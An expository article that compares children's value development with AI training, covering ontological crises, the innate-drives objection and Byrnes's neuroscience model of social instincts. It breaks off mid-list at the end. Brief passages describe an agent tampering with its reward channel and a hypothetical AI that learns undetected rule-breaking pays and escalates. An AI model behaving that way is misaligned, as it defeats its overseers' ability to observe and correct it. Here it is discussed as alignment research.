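# Innate drives and the comparison between children's value development and AI training

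## The argument from children's development and the objection from innate drives

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want them to pursue. This is difficult partly because a capable system revises the concepts in which it represents the world as it learns, and a goal that made sense in the old concepts may make no sense in the new ones. Between infancy and adolescence, children rebuild their ideas of what people are, what is alive and what things are made of, yet they seem to go on caring about many of the same things. Some alignment researchers take this as evidence that values can survive such a change in a learning machine too.

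Others reply that evolution gave children drives and emotional reactions that stay the same while their concepts change, and that AI systems have nothing similar. If those drives are what keep human values stable, the comparison with children is much less reassuring than it first appears.

### Ontological change

In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of concepts a learner uses to represent the world, and *ontological change* is the replacement or restructuring of those concepts. Much of this change is harmless. For example, someone who learns that whales are mammals does not stop caring about whales. The change becomes an *ontological crisis* when the learner's values no longer refer to anything in the new concepts.

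de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, set out the problem for an idealised decision-maker. The agent has a model of the world and a utility function, which gives a number to every state that the model allows, with higher numbers for better states. Suppose the model is classical physics and the goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal in terms of atoms. Now the agent switches to quantum physics. Atoms are not basic objects there, and the new model may not mention them at all. The old utility function needs facts about atoms as its input, and the new model supplies none.

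De Blanc proposes translating states of the new ontology, O₁, into states of the old one, O₀, because the agent's utility function U covers only the old states. A map φ takes each state of O₁ to its nearest counterpart in O₀, or to a probability distribution over several counterparts. The agent can then score a new state *s* as U(φ(*s*)), averaging where φ gives a distribution. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make it possible to simulate each model with the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see.

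De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs of a simple search was a φ that maps the new right-hand end to the old one and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end, as most people would have expected. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large models.

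Designers can also avoid the problem altogether by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs. A new theory of physics changes what the agent thinks exists, but not the set of possible sensor readings. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers arriving on a reward channel, whatever its current model of the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about effects on the world, the reward is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find ways to tamper with it. He adds in passing that humans and other animals rely partly, though not entirely, on this sort of reinforcement. That remark matters here because the objection from innate drives is in effect a claim about how large the part is. De Blanc ends by recommending that someone find out how people re-interpret their own values when their ontologies change.

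### The argument from children

Take a small child who gets upset when another child cries. For her, crying and being sad are one and the same thing. A few years later she has learned that people can hide what they feel, and can fake what they don't. A feeling is now something inside a person, and tears are only evidence of it. The old object of her concern, sadness-that-is-crying, has no exact counterpart in the new scheme. Yet she is still moved by another person's distress. If anything her concern has become more accurate: she may shrug at a cousin who is putting it on, and worry about a friend who is holding back tears. (This is a simplified illustration, and real children's ideas about feelings change more gradually than this.)

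In de Blanc's terms, the child has found a good φ, and nobody wrote it for her. The *developmental existence proof* builds on cases like hers. An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing one instance of it, and this one runs as follows:

1. Children have values, meaning lasting tendencies to favour or avoid things, which they express through the concepts they have at the time.
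2. Those concepts undergo ontological change during childhood.
3. Many of the values persist through the change.
4. A child is a learning system, who acquires her concepts, and at least much of the content of her values, during her own life.
5. Therefore the values of a learning system can survive ontological change.
6. AI systems are learning systems too. So their values might survive such change, and whatever does the work in children may be something that engineers can find and reuse.

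Step 5 needs only one good example of a change in world view that leaves people's values intact. A first course in quantum mechanics generally does so, although the change in ontology is enormous. Other changes, such as losing a religious faith, can upset people's values, but this doesn't undermine the argument. Step 6 is different because it moves from one kind of learning system to another, and the hope about AI depends on that step.

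Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made the general case in 2022 for treating humans as evidence about alignment. Their main example was the problem of building an AI that cares about real diamonds and keeps caring about them when its understanding of physics changes. Researchers had approached this problem through idealised agents such as AIXI. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds. Those people came to care through some real process in their brains, so an explanation exists whether or not anyone has found it. A speculative design comes with no such guarantee. To explain the mechanism, Turner and Pope wanted to know which reward circuits had to fire, how often, and what concepts a person already had to have when they did. They were not arguing that machines will turn out tolerably well because people do.

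### Values, drives and rewards

The dispute depends on distinguishing values, drives and reward, which everyday talk about what a child "wants" does not separate. A *value* includes learned concepts. For example, a child cannot wish that her friend not be hurt without some idea of a friend and of hurt. A *drive* is an innate disposition to find certain states rewarding or aversive, as with hunger, pain or distress at separation. *Reward*, which can be negative, is the signal that a drive produces at a given moment and that learning then uses. When the friend cries and the child feels a pang, the pang is a reward signal, her inborn disposition to feel such pangs is a drive, and her settled wish to see the friend comforted is a value.

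Whether an innate drive lies behind that pang is an empirical question. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, thinks one does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he calls it "Sympathy Reward", which gives a person negative reward for thinking that a friend is feeling displeasure and positive reward for thinking that the friend is feeling pleasure. He distinguishes such a drive from the concept that shares its name. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he explains that a drive related to altruism is innate circuitry that helps make altruistic acts motivating, and that we shouldn't expect such circuits to match English words for emotions one to one.

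Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) treats the brain as running two learning processes at once. One updates beliefs. A person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact, but their desires stay the same. The other updates desires in response to reward, so a person who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again. Both beliefs and desires change over a lifetime, but in this view the rule that determines what counts as rewarding is largely inborn. A *fixed signal* is a reward or emotional signal whose rule does not change when the learner's concepts change.

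AI developers have their own vocabulary for these matters, and a few terms are unavoidable:

- *Weights* are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which together determine what output it gives for any input.
- *Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training; for a language model it means adjusting the weights, over a vast quantity of text, until the model predicts well what comes next.
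- *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller body of chosen examples or feedback, to shape how it behaves.
- *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system acts, receives a number as reward, and adjusts so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
- A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring.

The name "value function" is unfortunate because a value function predicts reward. Whether it counts as a value in the sense that children have values depends on one's theory of motivation. Byrnes thinks the brain's value function is roughly where desires are.

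### The objection in four premises

The objection grew out of an older dispute about whether raising an AI kindly could make it kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) is named after a story in which a spaceship captain finds a lever on an alien ship, assumes that it makes the ship dematerialise, and takes it home to use on his own ship. Yudkowsky argues that loving parenting is a similar lever, because it works on a child only through machinery that natural selection has already built. He borrows a point from evolutionary biology to explain this. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, since it must also detect the cold and grow fur in response. But an onlooker sees only the cold followed by the fur, and so attributes the fur to the cold.

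Byrnes makes the same point by noting that people who raise a wolf or a chimpanzee in a loving home do not end up with a human child. He thinks upbringing matters, but only alongside the right innate social instincts. *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes normal child development to a large and complex set of human drives. It argues that even the difference between a cruel child and a kind one lies within a range that human brains are predisposed towards.

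All of this is about how a child comes to have her values, whereas the existence proof is about how she keeps them. The older argument carries over easily, however. Yudkowsky's explanation of why people overlook the machinery is that it never varies, and people notice what varies. Someone who watches a child's concepts change while her concern for others stays the same could make exactly this mistake, crediting her learning with a stability that comes from something constant underneath. Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

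1. Humans have innate signals that stay fixed while their concepts change.
2. Those signals are what keeps human values continuous.
3. AI systems, as developers train them today, lack a counterpart.
4. So the continuity of children's values tells us little about AI.

The first is a claim about the brain. In the running example, it means that the pang a child feels at another's distress comes from inherited circuitry (Byrnes places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem), and that nothing the child learns about faked tears changes the rule that circuitry follows.

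The second claim is causal and goes well beyond the first, since a person could have fixed signals that play little part in keeping her values steady. The signals might also keep values steady in two different ways. They might preserve a learned concern while the concepts around it change. Or the child might lose the old concern along with her old concept of sadness, then learn a similar concern from the same signals. The two cases look alike from the outside, but in the second no learned value has survived.

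The third premise needs different support for different kinds of AI. Byrnes addresses this in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), which focuses on "Approval Reward", a proposed human drive that makes it pleasant to think that others approve of us. He argues that reinforcement learning agents will lack this drive unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models are a harder case, because they learn from human writing and show some of the behaviour that the drive produces in people. Pessimists regard that behaviour as fake or brittle. Byrnes does not take a side, partly because he does not expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are less reserved on their site, where they point out that a system that imitates a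 drunk person does not become drunk. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written dialogue with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky also extends the premise to future methods, and doubts that it would be enough for a few of the relevant mechanisms to turn out as they do in children.

The fourth claim is a conclusion from the other three, though it serves as a premise for anyone who goes on to argue that the human case gives no grounds for hope. Wet grass is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once one learns that the sprinkler was on. In the same way, Byrnes speaks of "explaining away" the reassuring fact that people mostly do not behave like psychopaths. If innate signals fully account for the steadiness of children's values, that steadiness is not evidence that learning alone produces steady values. Step 5 of the existence proof could still be true, but there is a problem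 at step 6, where the argument moves from children to machines.

Turner and Pope had anticipated a similar objection. They wrote that humans might have some special bias or architectural feature without which they would develop quite different values. If so, they suggested, that would be important to know.

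## How a fixed innate signal can stay attached to changing concepts

The first premise of the objection is that an innate signal keeps the same rule while a child's concepts change. A child who worries about a friend holding back tears is using an idea of hidden feelings that she formed some years after birth. The circuit behind the pang she feels is older than that idea, and nothing in it corresponds to hidden feelings or to friends. It is unclear how the circuit could react to these ideas at all, let alone keep reacting after she replaces them with better ones.

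Byrnes has proposed a fairly detailed mechanism. It is also relevant to the second premise, because it allows for both ways a value might last, only one of which requires the innate signal to keep arriving.

### Two systems, each with its own senses

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning system* includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It consists of learning algorithms that start with random settings, and it stores everything a person learns about the world. The *steering system* is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two old structures deep in the brain, and genes specify its circuits directly. It contains the drives and so produces reward.

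Suppose a toddler bites into her first strawberry. Taste signals go to both systems. A fixed rule in the steering system, roughly "sweet food is good when hungry", produces a reward. The learning system then adjusts its value function so that the thoughts active at that moment (the red fruit, the bowl, the idea of having some) predict reward. The next day she sees the bowl and reaches for it. She has learned the concept of a strawberry and a desire for one, while the innate rule about sweet food has stayed the same.

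Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, thinks this division helps explain differences between species. He writes in Asterisk that the learning parts of human and squirrel brains have largely the same structure, but humans learn to deceive one another and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering systems reward different things. The steering system is not completely fixed, though. He says it changes somewhat during life, but far less than the cortex does.

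A steering system needs its own senses because it cannot rely on the cortex for information, at least early on. A newborn's cortex, for example, has not yet learned what a face is. In mammals, a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus receives visual input and detects movement, faces and threats by fixed rules, often before the cortex has finished processing the scene. These detectors are crude, and Byrnes compares them to detectors of blobs and textures of motion. A spider detector like this will respond to a centipede and miss a venomous spider that sits still. It will keep making those mistakes even after a person has learned a lot about animals, because the detector does not change as her understanding grows.

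Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have detectors for members of their own species, because nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else when they mate, fight, huddle or raise young. In humans, these detectors would respond to faces, the way people walk, voices and certain kinds of touch. He proposes that they all switch on a single signal in the steering system. He calls this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). Here, "person flag" means the human version.

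### The symbol grounding problem

A face detector provides only a small part of what the steering system needs to respond to friendship. Byrnes gives an example in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. An acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and this hurts him. A pattern of active neurons in his cortex represents Rita, her remark and its implication. He learned every part of that pattern during his own life. Somehow it has to trigger a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that does not represent politics, stupidity or Rita.

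Researchers call this a *symbol grounding problem*, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols in a thinking system get connected to what they stand for. In the running example, one group of neurons in the child's cortex comes to mean "friend" and another comes to mean "sad". These neurons have no labels, and the genes cannot specify how to wire them because their location depends on what she learns.

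Byrnes argues that learning alone can't explain how the brain makes this connection, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when its output is right, and the brain has to compute that signal from something. For the algorithm to learn that a certain pattern in the cortex should produce a pang, a pang must at least sometimes occur for reasons that don't depend on having already recognised the pattern.

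### Learned predictors

The crude detectors can provide those occasions. A *learned predictor*, a circuit that learns which concepts predict a particular steering signal, turns them into a reaction to concepts. Byrnes calls this circuit a Thought Assessor or short-term predictor, and he thinks most such circuits are in the striatum and amygdala. Each predictor receives many inputs from the learning system, sends one output to the steering system, and gets a correction signal back from it.

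*Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains the idea using the fear of spiders. A brainstem detector responds to a skittering shape and makes the person jittery. A predictor learns to forecast the jitteriness by strengthening its connections from inputs that tend to be active just before the reaction and weakening the connections that don't help. After enough encounters with spiders, it responds to the detailed sight of a spider, the word "spider", cobwebs and a particular corner of the basement.

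On Byrnes's account, the genes supplied an output line with a permanent meaning (roughly, "jitteriness is coming") and a procedure for finding whatever inputs make the forecast accurate, so they never had to locate the spider concept. If the person later reorganises her ideas about small crawling things, the line keeps its meaning and the same procedure can attach the new concepts to it.

Laughter shows the same thing over a longer stretch of development. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory that a hypothalamic circuit produces laughter when there are mild signs of danger but nothing else suggests a serious problem. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, older children at jokes, and adults sometimes from social awkwardness. On this theory, the trigger is always slight threat combined with general safety, but a predictor learns to detect that combination in increasingly abstract situations.

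Marblestone also points to earlier work with a similar structure, a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn to recognise hands. The model starts with a simple innate cue, one object causing another to move. Hands often cause the movement, so the cue can serve as a rough label for "hand". With an innate face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, the learner can then use its concept of a hand to begin working out where other people are looking.

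The predictor can cause the steering system's reactions as well as forecast them. When the steering system has no strong evidence of its own, it uses the predictor's output as the actual signal, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". For example, if somebody says there is a spider behind you, the predictor forecasts jitteriness, and that forecast makes you jittery even though you haven't seen a spider.

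Under this arrangement, a prediction that causes what it predicts generates no error, and without an error the predictor doesn't change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes connects this with what Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors". If the mere idea of spiders causes strong arousal, nothing in the brain registers that a harmless garden spider didn't warrant it. The fear can persist through thousands of harmless encounters, and getting rid of it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. This complicates the objection, because the learned part of such a reaction is keeping it in place, and the innate detector may have contributed nothing for years.

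### From one's own feelings to someone else's

The child's pang at another child's distress needs a further step, because her steering system has direct access to her own feelings but has to react to someone else's.

According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the brain keeps a fixed innate signal attached to changing concepts by reusing a predictor that it has trained on the child herself. This predictor forecasts her own displeasure from her concepts of bodily feeling. It has an easy association to learn, since the idea of feeling bad goes with feeling bad. It updates only when she is attending to her own body. When she notices her friend, the person flag turns on and her attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second. She is still thinking in terms of feelings, but they are now the feelings she associates with the friend, and the predictor responds to them as it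 would to her own.

The steering system can now use two signals, the person flag and an active predictor of displeasure. A circuit that requires both will respond when another person seems to be feeling bad, even though it contains no concept of another person's mind. Byrnes calls the brief borrowed reaction a "transient empathetic simulation", but warns that even this term may overstate what happens, since the concept of the friend may simply have come to imply the concept of being upset.

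The response then depends on a further variable, which runs from friend to enemy. A friend's apparent displeasure produces negative reward, which is the root of compassion, while an enemy's produces positive reward. A third quantity, momentary physiological arousal, scales the response up or down according to how much seems to be at stake. For example, Byrnes suggests that people may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's mood.

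The model can account for the cousin who fakes tears. Once the child understands pretence, she no longer represents the cousin as feeling bad, so the displeasure predictor has nothing to respond to and she feels no pang. The rule in her steering system has not changed, but it gives a different result because one of its inputs comes from her concepts, which have improved. This qualifies the first premise. On this account, the rule behind the social signal is innate, but the signal on any given occasion depends partly on what she has learned.

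### Why the predictor for people learns only in their presence

People often think about others who are not in the room. This would be a problem for a learned predictor that forecast the person flag and updated all day. Each time a child thought of an absent friend, her face and voice detectors would find nobody. If the predictor updated on that result, it would soon learn that thoughts of friends are not followed by people, and it would stop responding to those thoughts.

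Byrnes's solution is that the steering system also controls when predictors learn. In his spider example, someone is daydreaming about a pop singer when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. If the predictor learned at once, it might attach jitteriness to the singer. Instead, the brainstem first pulls the person's attention to the spider, and the predictor updates only once their thoughts are about the spider. During daydreams and memories, the predictor still produces output, but its learning rate (how much it adjusts for a given error) is zero or close to zero.

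*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes a more extreme case, imprinting. A gosling fixes on a conspicuous object that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and follows it from then on. The object is usually its mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a "mommy" predictor during those few hours. The correction signal then stays at zero permanently, so the gosling keeps whatever the predictor has learned. Byrnes offers this explanation as practice in thinking about such circuits, and says he doesn't know the research on imprinting well enough to be sure of it.

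On his account, the human predictor for people opens and closes repeatedly, updating when the senses pick up an actual person and stopping when they don't. The gosling's predictor closes for good, so when concepts change, it keeps its old connections and can't form new ones. The human predictor can correct itself whenever a person is present.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment called "Omega hates aliens" to show how far such a predictor can generalize. A supernatural being called Omega offers him a button that would put a speck of dust in an intelligent alien's eye and prevent 100,000 humans from ever contracting HIV. The alien lives too far away for any signal ever to pass between them, and nobody will know what he did. He presses the button. Omega returns every day with a worse bargain. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small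 bubble tea for his spouse, and of course he refuses.

He then imagines an AI in training that gets reward only for its visible behaviour. It breaks a rule in some small, deniable way, nobody notices, and it does better as a result. After this happens repeatedly, it learns that undetected rule-breaking is rewarded, and it moves on to worse things. In both stories, increasingly antisocial options carry no outside consequences, so why does only the AI get worse?

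Byrnes answers in part that his own case did have a consequence. The thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant to him, and that unpleasantness is negative reward, as real as the negative reward from stubbing a toe. But this leaves the question of why the thought is unpleasant. He has never seen these aliens, and if they have no faces and talk by gurgling, his innate detectors would not respond to them even at close range. He cares because his predictor learned from humans who were physically there, and it now responds to the idea of a person-like being in pain. Nothing that happens while he thinks about absent beings can train that response away. Byrnes thinks the same mechanism helps explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their friends whenever the friends are out of sight.

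In a comment on Byrnes's essay, one reader doubted that compassion naturally extends so far. The reader argued that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering daily without objecting, and that concern for distant strangers owes more to culture and explicit reasoning than to instinct. Byrnes's model can accommodate this indifference, since it allows the friend-or-enemy setting to reverse the sympathetic response and low arousal to mute it. But because the model fits both concern for invisible aliens and indifference to visible slaves, neither gives it much support. The Omega case illustrates what the mechanism would do if it exists, but neuroscience would have to establish whether it does.

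### A worked example

A small calculation shows what happens to a learned value when the concepts underneath it change. It is an illustration with invented numbers, much simpler than anything Byrnes proposes. The learner adjusts itself by a standard error-correcting rule:

w ← w + η(r − w·x)x

Here *x* has a 1 for each of the learner's concepts that is currently active and a 0 for each that isn't. The weights *w* represent how good or bad each concept is. The learner's prediction is w·x, the sum of the active concepts' weights. The actual signal is *r*, so the bracketed term is the prediction error. The learning rate η, here 0.5, sets how much of the error the learner corrects each time.

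At first the child has a single concept, "crying", whose weight has settled at −1 because crying has regularly come with a signal of −1. Then she replaces it with two new concepts, "really sad" and "pretending". Both start at a weight of 0 because she has no history with either. Her prediction when she meets a sad friend now depends on what other mechanisms are in place.

| | Signal after the change | Old concept "crying" | Weight on "really sad" at the start and after one, two and three encounters | Prediction for a sad, crying friend |
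|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | None | Gone | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Stays at 0 |
| Case B | −1 for real sadness, 0 for pretence | Gone | 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 | Approaches −1 |
| Case C | None | Still active, weight −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 from the start |

In case A the new weights never change, so the child can tell real sadness from pretence but does not care about either. Byrnes raises this possibility for AI in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A system might replace a confused old concept such as "human flourishing" with new ones that start out neutral, which would leave it indifferent to people. He thinks a human whose old concepts proved confused in the same way would consider the new situation from different angles and consult their social instincts until they had a feeling about it.

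Case B restores that source of feeling. The first time the child meets real sadness, she predicts 0 and the signal is −1, so the weight becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5. The second time it becomes −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.75, and the third time it reaches −0.875. Pretence comes with a signal of 0, so its weight stays at 0. Her concern returns in a better form than before, since it no longer extends to faked tears. When she is with a sad friend, she feels the pang at full strength from the first encounter. Her predictions lag behind, so for a while she gives too little weight to a friend's feelings when she is only planning what to do.

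In case C no signal arrives, but the old concept stays active alongside the new ones. A sad friend in tears activates both "crying" and "really sad", so the prediction is −1 + 0 = −1. The concern carries over immediately, along with the old mistakes. The prediction is also −1 for a cousin in fake tears, and it is 0 for a friend who is sad but not crying, unless the thought of sadness is enough to reactivate the old concept.

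Case C also depends on how the learner treats a missing signal. If it treats it as a signal of 0, then a crying, sad friend produces an error of 0 − (−1) = 1, and the rule adds 0.5 to both active weights. "Crying" goes to −0.5 and "really sad" to +0.5. These cancel, so the learner loses its reaction after a single encounter. Worse, a sad friend who isn't crying would get a prediction of +0.5, as if her sadness were welcome. The value survives only if the learner makes no update when no signal comes, or if, as in defer-to-predictor mode, it uses its own prediction as the signal, so that r equals w·x, the bracket is 0 and the weights don't change.

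A real child might well have both an active old concept and a continuing signal. If her weights for "crying", "really sad" and "pretending" start at −1, 0 and 0, and she alternately meets real tears (signal −1) and faked tears (signal 0), the weights approach −2/3, −1/3 and +2/3. She then reacts correctly to everyone in tears, because "pretending" cancels the remaining weight on "crying" when the tears are faked. But her reaction to a sad friend who hides her tears is only −1/3, a third of the proper concern, until she has met some people who are sad without showing it.

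### Two kinds of persistence

Cases B and C are the two ways a value might last. In case B, the source of the value persists and rebuilds it. In case C, the learned value itself persists, even if the signal that first created it stopped long before.

Removing the innate signal just before the concepts change distinguishes cases B and C. Case B becomes case A, in which the child understands sadness but is indifferent to it. Case C is unchanged, provided that the absence of the signal doesn't count as evidence.

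The second premise of the objection is in effect that children are mostly in case B. If they are mostly in case C, their development shows something about learning itself, which would transfer more easily to a machine. Byrnes's model places them partly in each. When no people are around, the model's predictor for people relies on what it has already learned, as in case C. The signal can correct and rebuild the predictor when people are present, as in case B. The model does not specify how much each process contributes, which is an empirical question.

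### What neuroscience supports and what Byrnes adds

Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory and describes it as supported by neuroscience but "far from validated in its details". The evidence is strongest for its broad outline. Mammals have a largely innate visual pathway through the superior colliculus, separate from the visual cortex. The activity of some dopamine neurons closely tracks reward-prediction error, the bracketed quantity in the update rule. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that shape social behaviour, including one involved in something like loneliness.

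There is also evidence for specialised training signals in fruit flies, though they are only distantly related to humans. Marblestone points out that the flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where the fly forms associations. One would expect roughly this arrangement if a brain trained many predictors side by side. In Byrnes's version, a human brain would have hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

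The most suggestive evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. So the reward depends on a comparison with something the bird has learned, which a purely innate rule could not make. When the bird practises alone, the feedback is sharp, but when it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stays as it is. This shows that a brain can switch learning off in one social setting and on in another, but it is still far from showing that human brains do so for compassion.

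Researchers dispute even the starting claim that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins among those likely to agree with most or all of it, and says that George Ellis and Mark Solms come close in a 2017 book. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it, as would the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, because they think evolution supplies the mind with more specific content. If they are right and a child is born with something like a concept of a person, the symbol grounding problem is smaller than Byrnes believes, and her values are anchored in the learning system as well as the steering system.

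In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes rates his confidence in each part of his account. He calls the division between innate detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid", a stronger claim than Marblestone makes. He feels fairly good about his accounts of the control of attention and learning rates and of how the brain reads other people's feelings, though these ideas are newer. He calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and at best oversimplified. The latest version of the paper (2026) is still a preprint.

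Byrnes does not know where the person flag is, but guesses that it is a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He suggests that experimenters could look for it by finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and then studying each place it sends its output. He also does not know how the brain would set a predictor's learning rate to zero. The steering system might cancel the error signal or send a separate chemical signal that stops learning, or the cortex might be less active when a person is imagining something. The Omega case and the claim that concern for others persists when they are absent both depend on this part of the model.

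## Which drives and emotional circuits are innate, and how fixed they are

The objection's first premise is true only if human drives and emotional signals are both inherited and fixed. There is good evidence that simple drives are inherited, but poor evidence that anything resembling morality is. Whether these drives and signals are fixed is harder to judge because "fixed" has several meanings, and an inherited circuit can be fixed in one sense but change in another.

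### Newborns and faces

Byrnes's model needs innate detectors that can pick out other people before a baby has any concept of a person. Faces are the best-studied case. Researchers moved a simple face-like pattern, with two spots for eyes and one below them for a mouth, in front of babies a few hours old and watched how well the babies followed it. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals can do at birth or hatching, covers two such studies, one by Goren and colleagues and one by Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues (1991). The babies followed the face-like pattern better than a scrambled face, a blank shape, an upside-down face or another pattern with most of its features at the top.

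The upside-down face has the same spots and brightness as the upright one, so babies would follow both equally well if contrast were all that attracted them.

A baby a few hours old has already seen some faces, though, and newborns learn quickly. They prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, a preference they can't have inherited. Animals provide a better control, since an experimenter can keep them from seeing any face before the test. According to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face still prefer face-like patterns. The review concludes that face detection must come at least partly from an innate mechanism.

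It is less clear what the mechanism detects. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a systematic review, describes a rival explanation, the "top-heavy hypothesis". The part of the retina that sees the upper visual field has more receptors, so newborns may prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. One study found this preference whether or not the pattern was a face. That result is in tension with the finding that newborns follow faces better than other top-heavy patterns, and researchers still disagree about it.

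This dispute matters less to the objection than it might seem, because a crude detector only has to work in the surroundings babies live in, and most of the top-heavy patterns that move around near a newborn are probably faces. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* explains that Johnson and Morton proposed an innate mechanism below the cortex, "Conspec", which responds to the rough geometry of a face. In their theory, Conspec only has to direct the baby towards faces, and a second mechanism in the cortex, "Conlearn", uses the resulting experience to learn to recognise them. This is close to Byrnes's arrangement of a crude detector that trains a learned one.

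By three months, babies no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns but still prefer faces. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* links this change to their experience with people. In the later version of Johnson and Morton's theory, Conspec stays active throughout life. If that theory is right, the innate detector keeps working after the behaviour that first revealed it has disappeared.

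None of this shows that babies care about anyone, since a face detector only directs attention.

### Cell types in the deep brain

If evolution specified many separate drives, the parts of the brain that produce them should contain a lot of specialised machinery. In 2023 several research groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort cells into types by the genes each cell is using. Chen and Macosko (2026) summarise the results in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The atlases contain thousands of types, and the variety is greatest in deeper regions, including the hypothalamus and the brainstem, even though the cortex and the cerebellum have the most neurons. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types with small local variations.

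Chen and Macosko explain this by the division between a learning system and a steering system. A general-purpose learner can grow by making more copies of the same unit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network by adding more weights. The cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in about six million years, apparently without needing many new cell types. Each innate behaviour, however, needs its own machinery, so the number of cell types grows with the number of behaviours. Swallowing, for example, needs a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in order and coordinates them with breathing so that food stays out of the airway. Almost none of that circuit would help make an animal thirsty.

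This is evidence for the division, but it has limits. Chen and Macosko's paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. They take the idea of the two systems from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent support. The cell counts are more independent, but they come from mice, and a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do. Many of them presumably help control breathing, temperature and digestion.

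The evidence about function is better for some drives. Chen and Macosko list experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, air hunger, itch or nausea. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. Chen and Macosko also count compassion and curiosity among the drives encoded in the steering system, but in the rodent experiments they cite for specific cell groups, the experience closest to compassion is social isolation.

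### A need for company in mice

The most detailed work on an inherited social drive comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with, kept them alone for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. They used females because males would have fought or tried to mate.

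The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent in contact with its companion when they were reunited. The effect levelled off after about five days of isolation, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the accumulated need. Hunger similarly grows with deprivation and fades as the animal eats.

Liu and colleagues then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent soon after a companion arrived. A separate group was silent during isolation and active during reunion. Recordings like these could merely reflect something happening elsewhere in the brain, so the researchers also switched the isolation neurons on and off with light:

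- When they activated the neurons in mice that lived in groups and had no need of company, the mice sought social contact anyway.
- When they activated the neurons before a reunion, the mice made more contact afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect.
- When activation happened only in one chamber of a cage, the mice avoided that chamber, which suggests that it felt unpleasant.
- When the researchers silenced the neurons, isolated mice sought less contact at the reunion.

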